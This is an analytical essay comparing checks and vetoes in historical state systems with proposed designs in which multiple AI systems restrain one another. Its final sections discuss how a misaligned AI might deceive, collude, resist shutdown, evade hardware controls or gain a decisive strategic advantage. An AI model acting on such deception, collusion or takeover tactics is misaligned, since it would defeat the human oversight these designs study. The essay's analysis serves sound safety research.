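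Hui argues that the would-be conquerors of Europe failed because they were weaker than Qin. From the 1490s, France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices instead of building an administration that could tax and recruit directly. She calls these methods "self-weakening expedients" because they raised an army quickly but gave away future revenue and control. Even a victorious king then had trouble holding a conquest or drawing revenue from it. She concentrates on the Habsburgs and Napoleon, but the argument also fits Louis XIV, who had a very large army and still relied on tax farmers and the sale of offices.

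European rulers also treated one another less brutally than Warring States rulers did. *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe* (Hui, 2010) stresses that victors rarely divided up a defeated state and usually let it back into the system. Poland-Lithuania was a major exception, and states that could tax and conscript bordered it on nearly every side.

Napoleon came much closer to Qin's result. The French Revolution had abolished the sale of offices and introduced conscription, direct rule and a national tax system. His opponents also made the same mistakes as the Warring States. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while he beat Austria and Russia, and he crushed Prussia the next year. Bavaria and others sided with him to gain land.

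Napoleon depended on allies far more than Qin did. Hui notes that allies supplied about half of the 600,000 men he led into Russia in 1812. The king of Qin reportedly raised 600,000 from his own subjects to conquer Chu. That would be at least 3% of the population of all seven Chinese states, which was about 20 million, while the French troops in the Russian invasion were about 1.2% of France's 25 million people. The comparison is rough, because ancient army figures are often inflated and Napoleon had another large French army in Spain. But it suggests why defections hurt him so badly. He had left Prussia and Austria with states and armies that they could rebuild, and both turned on him in 1813.

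The other big difference was Britain, a state with strong internal checks that helped preserve the balance between states. It could borrow cheaply under a parliament that lenders trusted, and it used the money to draw away France's allies and pay for new coalitions whenever an old one collapsed. Hui counts this public credit as a real strengthening of the state, unlike the French kings' loans. No member of the alliances against Qin could do what Britain did.

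Some scholars attribute Napoleon's defeat to overexpansion rather than balancing. Hui answers that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so success depends on attacking them in an order that keeps them from uniting. Qin managed this, but Napoleon did not. Both overexpansion and balancing seem necessary to explain his defeat, since the disaster in Russia gave his enemies an opportunity, but they still had to combine to use it.

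Geography is a rival explanation. Vidal Pérez (2024), in *Comparative analysis of the international systems of Ancient China and Modern Europe*, proposes that Europe's physical conditions and political fragmentation prevented a continental empire. Hui replies that mountains and great rivers also separated the Warring States. That reply works well for mountains but poorly for the sea, because Qin could march to all six of its rivals, while Napoleon never got an army across the Channel to Britain, which was financing his enemies.

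### How often balancing has worked elsewhere

Comparing only China and Europe cannot show which is the exception, so Kaufman and colleagues collected eight studies of seven state systems outside modern Europe. Two of the studies are about Rome. The other six cover the Middle East under Assyria; Greece and Persia; ancient India; the Warring States; the Americas before and during European conquest; and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

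The book defines hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and it counts a system as hierarchical if one power dominates most of it. A dominated state could therefore survive, and many did. Korea and Vietnam, for example, kept their own rulers while acknowledging the superiority of Ming China. Qin's complete annexation of its rivals was more extreme than the book's general finding.

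The eight studies are not a random sample either, so they can't reliably show how likely a balance is to hold. In farming societies, captured land and peasants added directly to the conqueror's power, so those systems may be a poor guide to places where conquest adds less power. New powers can also enter a system from outside, as Russia did in Europe, but no new great power emerged beyond the Warring States to oppose Qin. The studies are still enough to reject the claim that balancing works everywhere. After reviewing four books on the subject, Nexon (2009) similarly concluded in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* that international politics does not naturally tend toward balance, though a weaker version of the theory might survive.

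## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

Of the six orders described so far, four disappeared and two survived in some form. The figures for tax per head are again in days of a worker's wages and date from near the end of the eighteenth century.

| | Poland-Lithuania | Holy Roman Empire | Dutch Republic | Britain after 1688 | American Confederation | The six states facing Qin |
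|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | All deputies in an ordinary Sejm | Majority in each of three colleges, plus the emperor | All seven provinces for war, peace and new taxes | Majority in both houses, plus the king | Nine of thirteen states; all thirteen to amend | None; each ruler decided for himself |
| Default outcome | No new law or tax for the whole country | Old law stands; members keep their own taxes and armies | Provinces keep their existing taxes and quotas | Many taxes lapse | Congress has no tax of its own | Qin's victim fights alone |
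| Who could hold or buy a veto | Any deputy; foreign courts paid some | Emperor, each college, each religious party | Any province, often any town | King, Lords, Commons; the crown bought votes | Any state, on amendments | Any ruler could stay out; Qin bribed officials |
| Tax per head | Under 5 | No comparable figure | Over 20 | About 15 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Emergency procedure | Confederated Sejm, deciding by majority | Double or triple levies; regional associations | A stadtholder; deputies signing without orders | Ministers ran the war and answered to Parliament | A committee that lacked the main powers | Temporary alliances |
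| Size against rivals | Large country, tiny army | Large, but two members outgrew it | About a twelfth of France's people | About a third of France's people | Small, but an ocean away | Together larger than Qin at first |
| Fate | Neighbours divided it, 1772–1795 | Ended under French pressure, 1806 | French troops overran it, 1795 | Survived and usually won | Replaced its own constitution | Qin conquered them, 230–221 BC |

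The decision rule alone does not explain which polities survived. The Empire settled most matters by majority and still disappeared, while the Dutch needed unanimity for new taxes yet collected more per head than anyone else.

What happens when the parties fail to agree is a somewhat better guide. In Poland and America, the central government went without money, whereas the Dutch provinces each went on collecting their old taxes, which in Holland were very high. British taxes could lapse too, but the king and Parliament both wanted to win the war, and they could try again within months.

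All four of the orders that disappeared had a stronger power on their land border or among their own members. The two survivors, Britain and the United States, were protected by the sea. Neither had a unanimity rule by 1789, since Britain had never used one and the Americans had just abandoned theirs. Six cases are too few to tell whether the sea or the voting rule did more to save them. Larger datasets can help, and two studies mentioned in earlier sections are the most useful.

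### When money decides wars

The model by Gennaioli and Voth, in which two rulers decide how far to centralize their taxes, comes down to a little algebra. Each ruler chooses the revenue, *R*, that his tax system will yield per period. He starts with the local power holders who are easiest to buy off or crush, so each further step costs more than the last, and the total cost is *c*R². The number *c* measures how divided his country is. If peace is certain, he enjoys the revenue for two periods, and his gain is:

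2R − *c*R²

This is largest at R = 1/*c*, so a ruler whose country is twice as divided builds a tax system half the size.

Now suppose that war breaks out with probability θ. Each ruler then spends his first period's revenue on fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second period. In the simplest version, the chance that ruler H defeats ruler F is:

p = ½ + λ(R_H − R_F)

Here λ measures how much money matters in war. Ruler H chooses R_H to maximize θp(R_H + R_F) + 2(1 − θ)R_H − *c*_H R_H², and the best choice is:

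R_H = (1 − ¾θ) ÷ (*c*_H − θλ)

In the numerator of this result, the threat of war discourages the ruler from building a tax system, because war uses up one period's revenue and he may lose the other. In the denominator, it encourages him, because extra revenue improves his chance of seizing his rival's. The encouragement is stronger only if λ is greater than ¾*c*. This threshold is lower for a cohesive country than for a divided one, so there is a range in which the same military technology leads the ruler of the cohesive country to tax more than he would in peace and the ruler of the divided country to tax less.

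For example, suppose the chance of war is one half, and *c* is 1 in the cohesive country and 1.2 in the divided one.

| | Revenue, cohesive country | Revenue, divided country | Chance that the cohesive country wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain peace | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| Threat of war, λ = 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56% |
| Threat of war, λ = 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 71% |

When money matters little in war, both rulers build smaller tax systems than they would in peace, because even the richer one has a good chance of losing everything. When money matters more, the ruler of the cohesive state builds a larger tax system than he would in peace, while the ruler of the divided state still builds a smaller one. If money matters even more, both build larger tax systems than they would in peace.

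The divided ruler in this example still raises more at 0.8 than at 0.4. For him to tax less as money becomes more important, Gennaioli and Voth have to assume that his money also buys less on the battlefield than his rival's, perhaps because his army is smaller.

They also work out what happens if a ruler can promise local power holders a share of the taxes, for instance through an assembly. The promise costs him revenue but reduces their resistance. Within limits, he gains more from the reduced resistance than he gives away, so a ruler who accepts some checks can end up with more money. In this model, a country can therefore be cohesive and still have a parliament.

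### What the battles show

To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and checked whether the side with the larger tax revenue won in the 257 for which they had the necessary figures. If the richer side's advantage grew by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), its chance of victory rose from 54.5% to 62.8%. Having a larger population made no consistent difference.

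Gennaioli and Voth argue that money became decisive only after about 1650, as fortresses, firearms training and standing armies made war more expensive. The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 for the earlier period and 0.62 for the later one. They call the later figure highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. The earlier figure is based on just 38 battles. Judging from their reported statistics, the gap of 0.17 has a margin of error about six times its size in either direction, at the usual standard of confidence, so it could easily be due to chance.

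They then looked at which states raised taxes as money became more important in war. They measured how divided a country was by its area, its ethnic mix and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300. After 1650, the tax burden fell from one half-century to the next in a third of the observations of divided countries and an eighth of those of cohesive ones. Taxes rose in both groups when money mattered more in war, but about two and a half times as steeply in the cohesive group. This difference is statistically significant at the 10% level in one version of the analysis and narrowly misses that level in another, which allows for fixed differences between countries. There are only 53 observations, 19 of them from divided countries.

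The results for individual countries are more useful for judging checks. Taxes responded most strongly in cohesive states such as England and Prussia, although England had a powerful parliament and Prussia had suppressed its estates. They hardly responded at all in Poland-Lithuania or the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman sultan could tax without the consent of a parliament or any other formal veto holder, but this did not give him control of his empire's money. His revenue per head fell slightly, from 1.7 days' wages in 1500 to 1.5 in 1780.

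### Towns, landlords and assemblies

Karaman and Pamuk recorded directly whether each of their twelve states had an assembly with a say over taxes, along with the share of its people living in towns of at least 10,000. Their data contain 217 observations, each covering one state in one decade. They measured the pressure of war in casualties per 1,000 inhabitants per year, and split each war's casualties evenly between the two sides so that losing badly would not count as extra pressure.

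The average yearly tax per head in the sample was 7.3 days' wages. It was about two days higher for each additional war casualty per 1,000 people, and 0.3 to 0.5 days higher for each additional percentage point of the population living in towns. Having an assembly made no significant difference in any of the eight versions of this analysis.

An assembly did matter when they let its effect in wartime depend on the size of the towns. For each casualty per 1,000 people, a representative regime raised more tax per head than an authoritarian one by this many days' wages:

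−13.18 + 164.27 × U

U is the urban share of the population. The result is negative when U is below 8% and positive when it is above. During the Thirty Years War, for example, about 2.2% of Austria's people lived in towns and its war pressure was about 0.4. The formula gives (−13.18 + 3.61) × 0.4, or roughly −4, so Karaman and Pamuk estimate that Austria would have raised about four more days' wages per head without its assemblies. Under the same pressure, a country with 15% of its people in towns, the lowest level in the Dutch Republic, would raise about 4.6 more days' wages per head with an assembly. Few decades were that violent, and at the average pressure of 0.15 the gain would be under two days' wages.

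The 8% threshold is approximate. It ranges from 7.3% to 11.5% in other versions, and the difference between the regimes is statistically clear only below about 5% and above about 11%. England crossed the threshold around 1640, so by this estimate its parliament hindered war finance under the early Stuarts and helped it after 1688. France became urban enough to cross it around 1680, and by the same estimate its authoritarian regime, which had suited a more rural country, then began to hinder war finance.

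In an earlier version of their paper, Karaman and Pamuk conclude that rural states with representative regimes, such as Poland-Lithuania and Hungary, collapsed under the pressure of war. Their data don't support so broad a conclusion. Austria and Sweden were also rural states with representative regimes for long periods, and both survived. Austria also raised tax revenue equal to 10 to 20 days' wages per head.

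Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because rulers tended to call an assembly when they expected it to agree to a tax. Karaman and Pamuk tried to address this by predicting each state's regime from the one it had 50 or 100 years earlier, and the pattern held. It also held when they left out Poland-Lithuania, which is the most famous failure but has patchy tax records.

Karaman and Pamuk's measure does not account for the liberum veto. It records only whether an assembly had a say over taxes, so the Sejm gets the same score as the English Parliament. They can therefore estimate the effect of having an assembly, but not how much worse the effect is when the assembly requires unanimity.

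### The small states that lasted

Both studies assume that states able to raise a lot of money had an advantage in war. If so, small and weak states should have steadily disappeared as war grew more expensive. Scott Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, counted every European state between 1100 and 1790 and found that they did not. The typical state stayed small throughout the centuries when armies and fortresses were growing, and small states were more likely to survive than large ones. He argues that parts of Europe were fragmented because economic development and the growth of towns gave small places the means to stay independent.

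A weak state can survive among strong neighbours. In the Holy Roman Empire, an abbey with five soldiers could last for centuries. But counting states gives that abbey the same weight as France, so the typical state can remain small while a few large ones take over most of the land. *War Did Make States* (2023) examines territory instead and finds that warfare played a crucial part in the expansion of European states, both before and after the French Revolution.

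Abramson's period also favours the small states because it ends in 1790. The Dutch Republic, the Empire and two thirds of Poland-Lithuania still existed then. By 1806 all three had gone, along with more than a hundred of the Empire's members. His evidence shows that such states could survive for a very long time, but it doesn't show that they could survive neighbours with the armies of the 1790s.

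### Two ways out of gridlock

War may also have affected taxation differently in Europe because of how European monarchies began. In *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025) point out that medieval parliaments controlled war taxes while kings decided how to spend them. A parliament that could not audit the king had good reason to refuse him money. This stalemate became more dangerous as war became more expensive, and it could be ended if either the king took over taxation or parliament took over spending.

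In 1500, all 101 territories studied, across nine monarchies, divided the two powers between crown and parliament. By 1789, more than half had given both to the crown and about 10% had given both to parliament. Slightly under 40%, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided them. An attempt to reduce parliament's control over taxes in a given territory was 3.6 percentage points more likely each year if the monarch had been at war for the whole of the previous decade than if he had been at peace throughout.

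Kings won more often than parliaments because a king was one person with money to spend who could deal with his territories one at a time, while the defenders of parliament's rights had to organize together. The same advantage helped Qin. In all but one case, though, the new absolutist monarchies got their war funds by letting regional assemblies or towns control part of the spending. The centralized rivals of Poland and the Dutch Republic were therefore less centralized than they are reputed to be.

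Britain looks less like an exception in Cox and colleagues' account, because the stalemate between king and Parliament that held it back before 1688 was common across Europe. But their study covers only hereditary monarchies whose parliaments decided by majority, so it does not show how Poland-Lithuania would fit.

### Few cases and too many explanations

Poland-Lithuania, the Empire and the Dutch Republic became famous examples because they fell, which makes them a poor sample for judging how dangerous checks are. Suppose Europe had 30 states with strong checks and 30 without, and ten in each group fell. A historian who studied only the ten fallen states with checks could find a harmful veto in every one, even though checks made no difference to survival. To estimate the danger, the historian would also need to study the 20 states with checks that survived and the 30 without checks.

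Switzerland was a loose league of cantons with hardly any central government, and it lasted until France invaded in 1798. France also annexed Piedmont in 1802, although its rulers had governed without an assembly since the sixteenth century. The Dutch Republic and the Holy Roman Empire both fell to an expanding France within eleven years of each other, so they hardly count as two separate tests.

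Cox and colleagues have a related problem because they included only territories that lasted until 1789. That choice is reasonable for studying how institutions changed, but it makes their data unsuitable for studying which states disappeared.

Size and geography also make it hard to isolate the effect of institutions. The Dutch Republic had too few people to match France under any constitution. Size cannot explain Poland-Lithuania's fall in the same way, because before the first partition it had about 12 million people, more than twice as many as Prussia. Poland did have open borders with three military powers, but it had occupied much the same plains in the sixteenth century, when its Sejm worked and its neighbours were weaker.

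Changes within a single country are more informative, since its location stays the same. But rulers and parliaments usually change the rules during a crisis, which makes the effects of the new rules hard to separate from those of the crisis. English tax receipts, for example, rose after 1688 during a huge war, and Karaman and Pamuk find that war raises taxes by itself.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that there is a general law that checked states lose to centralized ones. It supports reasonably well the narrower claim that an assembly hurts war finance when its members don't want a strong state. The evidence is weakest on unanimity, because only a handful of states ever required it for their most important decisions.

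### Hungary and the European Union

In the Council of the European Union, the 27 member governments still normally have to agree unanimously on foreign policy and on changes to the Union's long-term budget. Philip Wasielewski, a former CIA officer, compares this rule with the Polish one in *The Liberum Veto* and warns that it could destroy the Union too.

Wasielewski's main example is Hungary, which vetoed a €50 billion EU aid package for Ukraine in December 2023. The EU had just released €11 billion that it had withheld from Hungary over the state of its democracy, but was still withholding €23 billion. Hungary dropped the veto on 1 February 2024, after other members threatened to suspend its voting rights, and Wasielewski expected it to receive another €6.3 billion. Hungary had used its veto over one decision to bargain over another, as Polish deputies did.

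The comparison with Poland still goes too far. Hungary's veto delayed one measure for about seven weeks without cancelling everything else the Council had agreed. The other governments could also threaten Hungary with a real loss, while the Sejm had little leverage over a deputy backed by a rich patron or a foreign court.

Wasielewski proposes letting three quarters, seven eighths or 90% of the members decide. With 27 members, seven, four or three governments could then block a decision. But adopting any of these rules would require every member's consent.

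The governments have instead looked for ways around individual vetoes. The Union had frozen about €210 billion of Russia's central bank reserves under sanctions that lapsed unless all 27 governments renewed them every six months. In December 2025 the Council kept the reserves frozen under an economic emergency clause, which needs only 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population. Hungary and Slovakia objected but could not block the decision. It also changed the default, so that the money now stayed frozen unless the Council decided to release it.

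The same month, the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion and excused Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from liability for the loan. The American convention of 1787 had also let willing states go ahead without the others, but under its plan no holdout could stop them. The European plan still needed a unanimous change to the budget rules, and in February 2026 Hungary held up the loan in a dispute over its oil supply.

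## Proposals for AI systems that check one another

Like the Sejm or the Council of the European Union, a multi-AI order would have to settle who can block what, what happens when the parties disagree, and how to act quickly in an emergency. Some published designs give every major party a veto, some let AI agents vote, and others rely on independent AI systems to restrain one another without any joint decision.

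### Many AI systems instead of one

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, take their motto from *The Federalist 51* and apply Madison's idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outdoes humans at all intellectual tasks. They are answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that one AGI might suddenly pull ahead, take over the world and pursue whatever goal it had, and who therefore wanted its designers to get the goal right. Peterson and colleagues think this repeats the old search for the perfect ruler. They argue that designers who can control the first AGI's goal should also be able to keep it from taking over, and could then help many parties deploy AGIs at the same time so that none can dominate.

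That last step is doubtful. A company that could set its own AI's goal might be unable or unwilling to supply its rivals with equally good systems. Peterson and colleagues also agree with Bostrom that a sudden jump is more likely than a gradual one, and a sudden jump leaves less time for other AGIs to appear.

One proposal is an order in which people, firms and AI systems make requests of each other, and anyone can refuse. A refusal stops only that exchange, so nobody has a veto over what the others do together. But refusing is useless against an AGI that can break into your computer, so the proposal depends on much better security. Its best example of such security is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of security and withstood a simulated attack. The proof assumes that the hardware works as modelled, and most of the world's software runs on weaker foundations.

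For emergencies, Peterson and colleagues describe a defence against future weapons built with molecular machines. A network of automatic watchers would monitor each other as well as everyone else, and act immediately against any watcher that malfunctioned. All sides would have to switch it on together. Whoever finished first might attack before the others were ready, and they see "no simple answer" to this problem. The network would also hold an effective monopoly of force, which would put a lot of power in one system for a decentralized design.

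*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann 2024), an updated version of a book Duettmann wrote with Miller and Peterson, extends the argument from AI to civilization in general. She favours voluntary cooperation and defence systems in which many parties monitor and cross-check one another. She suggests cryptocurrency markets as a testing ground, since thieves there quickly ruin insecure software. Such markets test software reasonably well, but they can't show whether powerful AI systems would restrain each other.

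Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide power among four actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They count AI as an actor because of what it does, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and don't claim that it is conscious. They track five forms of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and want each actor to check the others, on the model of federalism and separated powers. They call their arguments largely conceptual and assume a liberal democracy with a market economy. Grouping AI systems into one category also leaves open whether those systems would restrain each other or act together.

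### A legislature of software agents

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a much more detailed constitution. It is for AI agents that belong to different owners and do business with each other online, where no single company can give orders to all of them. It has three branches:

- **Legislation:** the agents propose, debate and vote on rules. They write the rules as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that anyone can read.
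- **Execution:** ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts.
- **Adjudication:** humans judge what happened, and the penalties and rewards go to the person who owns each agent.

The agents rank the options, and the winner is the one that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. This is a form of majority rule, so no single agent has a veto. But each new rule must pass a check against the higher rules before it takes effect, and only humans can change the foundational contracts. If the agents can't agree on a contract for a new task, the foundational rules remain in force and the software has no authority to start work.

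AgentCity's emergency procedure is an automatic freeze, which halts suspicious work without waiting for a human. A new rule still has to go through the whole legislative process. Hamilton wanted an executive that could start things quickly as well as stop them, and AgentCity has no equivalent for its agents.

The design assumes that most owners are reasonable and keep their agents in line. It also relies on four kinds of "clerk" agents, which cannot vote but run the debates and turn the results into code. A faulty clerk could write a law that differs from what the agents agreed. Someone might notice, since the code is public, but Ruan and Zhang leave untrustworthy clerks to later work.

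A companion working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), proposes a stricter design in which an independent adjudicator must verify the output before the system releases any result or does anything irreversible. A slow adjudicator could therefore block action by not finishing. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it promotes the platform and token of NetX, the foundation where both Ruan and Zhang work.

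### A switch on each other's chips

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider checks between states. They propose putting a tamper-resistant processor next to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke an agreed rule.

In the simplest version of a mutual veto, AI chips would need an operating licence, and each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to use this power regularly, but it would give a bloc that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They also describe a licence that any one of the major states could grant, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips were disabled. The same hardware could therefore let each state veto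 either the use of the chips or their shutdown, depending on the licensing rule.

The chips would also enforce a common set of rules, and any change to the rules would need a cryptographic signature from every major state or bloc. This protects a state from hostile rules, but it also means that a rule change to address a danger has to wait until the least worried signatory agrees.

What happens when the approvers cannot agree matters here as much as it did in Poland. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that everyone had to install the new one. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, all the chips would lock, so any approver could demand concessions to prevent that. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could gain even more by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing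 rules. But with only three approvers, two could still threaten the third by refusing an extension.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a large majority change the rules. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it alone. They expect major states to insist on that many, which would give each of them a veto again. A permanent baseline that allows small computations, which they compare to a bill of rights, could make losing a vote more bearable, but it would be very hard to build at first.

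A state might also leave the agreement and race ahead. Aarne and Petrie model this with two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first bloc to defect would otherwise win, defecting pays only when:

W × (1 − d) × p > 1

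If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, a government gains from defecting only if *p*, its chance of winning, is above 74%. That is encouraging if defection is detected quickly, because the defector then has only a small head start. But these inputs are guesses, and a government that valued winning at 3 would defect with only a 38% chance of winning.

Nobody has built the full system. Companies already sell security chips, but Aarne and Petrie think most would not withstand a determined state. Inspectors would also have to watch production. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie call the ideas for preserving a balance of power radical and speculative.

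### Competing for one user

The best formal argument that misaligned AIs can check one another is in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). In its example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system aims to make the patient better but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the companies take part, the biases cancel out and the systems' goals average to the doctor's.

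In general, let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from taking action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the payoff of AI number *i*. The condition is that some set of weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant *c* satisfy this for every action and state:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

ε measures how far the user's goals are from the closest mix of the AIs' goals. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. This version of the theorem requires that an aligned AI could tell her enough to find her best action.

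They give an example with two AIs and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Both AIs know the truth, but the prosecutor AI always prefers a conviction and the defender AI always prefers an acquittal. These payoffs fit the example:

| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor AI | Defender AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty person | 2 | 2 | 0 |
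| Acquit a guilty person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict an innocent person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit an innocent person | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose first that each AI ignores the other. The prosecutor AI says "guilty" every time, which tells the judge nothing. The defender AI says "innocent" about all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", the odds are therefore even, and she acquits when in doubt. Her average score is:

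⅔ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) + ⅓ × 2 = 5/3

She would also score 5/3 by convicting everybody, so the two AIs have not helped her at all.

If the judge learned the truth, she would score 2, and the prosecutor AI would average 4/3 and the defender AI 2/3. Because the AIs' payoffs always add up to hers, whenever she scores less than 2, at least one AI is getting less than it would if she knew the truth, and it can gain by telling her. So no outcome that leaves her below 2 can be an equilibrium. Here the prosecutor AI would gain by telling her, since it was averaging only 2/3.

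The theorem's most important assumption is that the user makes the decision. The AIs can only talk, and their success depends entirely on what she then does, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that could act without her permission. The AIs must also compete, because the proof considers only one AI changing its behaviour at a time. If they could secretly bargain, they might not expose each other. Each AI must also commit in advance to how it will answer, and the user must draw the right conclusions from what she hears.

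The AIs' goals also have to differ in ways that can cancel out. If they all wanted to avoid being shut down and the user did not share that goal, no set of weights would remove it. Collina and colleagues show that a large enough group will probably satisfy the condition if each AI's goals equal the user's plus independent random errors. Their formula implies that about 415 AIs are enough for 95% confidence when there are ten possible actions, ten states of the world and an allowed error of 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, but AIs trained on similar data with similar methods probably share many of their errors.

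Collina and colleagues also consider a user who evaluates all the AIs and picks the one that serves her best. The same guarantee holds, even if an aligned AI could not tell her everything she needed to find the best action. An AI can influence her only if she picks it, which gives it an incentive to make her a better offer than its rivals do.

The paper's simple experiments used 100 differently worded prompts to make one language model act as 100 imperfect copies of a user. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single copy on 1,000 moral scenarios, and 71 to 75% less on film ratings. A plain average of the film ratings was worse than the best copy, so the weights matter. The film test used real people's ratings, but the "user" in the moral test was the same model with the original prompt. The paper also reports equilibria computed for small tables of payoffs. The user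 always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI often brought a large gain. These calculations did not involve real AI systems competing with each other.

### The designs by decision rule

| Closest rule | Designs | If the parties disagree | Fast procedure | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Aarne and Petrie, for changes to the chip rules | Chips lock, unless a majority extends the old rules | A bloc can switch off other blocs' chips | A description |
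| Majority | Ruan and Zhang, for the agents' laws | Foundational rules stand; no new work starts | Automatic freeze | Software design on a blockchain; a pre-registered experiment |
| Balance among independent powers | Peterson and colleagues; Duettmann; Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Each party uses its own powers | Automatic watchers, in the design by Peterson and colleagues | Descriptions |
| Balance, with a user who decides | Collina and colleagues | The user decides | None needed for the user to act | A proof and small simulations |

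Unlike the Warring States, the last design has a judge whom all the rivals need to persuade. This makes it the most promising of the four, but also the most dependent on humans staying in charge.

Of these proposals, AgentCity is the most developed as software. Ruan and Zhang pre-registered an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. Pre-registration makes it harder to pick a favorable measure after seeing the results, but a simulated economy is still an easier test than facing agents that can attack the blockchain or deceive the humans who judge them.

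They also review earlier tests of some of the parts. In one, committees of 3 to 11 language models made better decisions with ranked voting than with plurality voting, though all the models voted sincerely. Another repeated the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's experiments on shared resources with five AI agents. Ostrom's human groups achieved 37% of the possible gains without communication and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. The AI agents reached 100% with agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk.

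## Would a unified system outgrow a checked order?

Demosthenes envied Philip of Macedon because Philip could plan a campaign alone, keep it secret and start before Athens had voted. A unified AI system would have similar advantages over a multi-AI order. It could use every gain in money, computing power or knowledge at once, while the order's members reviewed each other's plans and vetoed some. If it were misaligned, it could also lie, steal and threaten people, tactics the order's members would probably have forbidden themselves.

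Small delays matter more when growth builds on itself. An AI system that finishes designing its successor a month early can also start on the next design a month early.

Nick Bostrom calls the extreme result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead needed depends on the opposition, since technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Destruction may be easier than domination, so an order that no rival could ever take over might still suffer a catastrophe.

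An actor could get this advantage by force. Forethought, a research organization, considers whether an actor could also get it just by growing. A system that only traded and invested might never attack anyone or break a rule. If the order's checks respond to attacks and broken rules, the order would then have no reason to act until that system was already very large.

### Copying the rival

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a reason to expect the order to keep its lead. Suppose a misaligned system holds 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI hold the other 99%. These people could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the rival, and each group could do whatever the rival does, such as building chip factories. Each group should then end up with about as much influence as the rival, which leaves people with 99% of the total.

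Christiano calls the premise the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has a similar strategy that gains them about as much. He adds that their influence must be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

This argument does not assume an alliance. The six states facing Qin lost partly because each left the fighting to the others, but the 99 groups can each keep up with their rival alone. They would still need each other if the rival attacked, because any one group alone would face an opponent of its own size.

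The idea that equal groups should expect equal influence comes from Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the players' shares add up to a fixed total. Her results cover only a particular kind of game, or a coalition that knows the other players' strategies in advance, and real rivals hide their plans. Critics also point out that a group destroyed by a first strike can't copy it afterward. Christiano's premise requires only that an equally good strategy exists. The checked order could find that strategy without watching its rival first, but would have to do so in time.

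Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as a reasonable starting point and studies how it could fail. He also notes that a large majority could simply stop the minority instead.

### Where checks make copying harder

Christiano lists eleven possible failures. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn how to align powerful AI at all, which would leave the 99 groups with no safe systems to use against their rival. Checks would also slow down groups that used imperfect systems, because they would spend time reviewing the systems' work and the rival would not. Other failures on his list, such as values that change from one generation to the next, have little to do with checks.

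Checks bear more directly on Christiano's worry about unity. Several AI systems whose goals are easy to state precisely might agree on a compromise and then act as one, while people, whose goals are vaguer, have to set up institutions to share power. Christiano thinks people have fairly good ways of sharing it. His 99 groups can also act independently, but in an order where each group needs the others' consent to build a data centre or train a new model, they cannot copy a fast rival even if they all want to.

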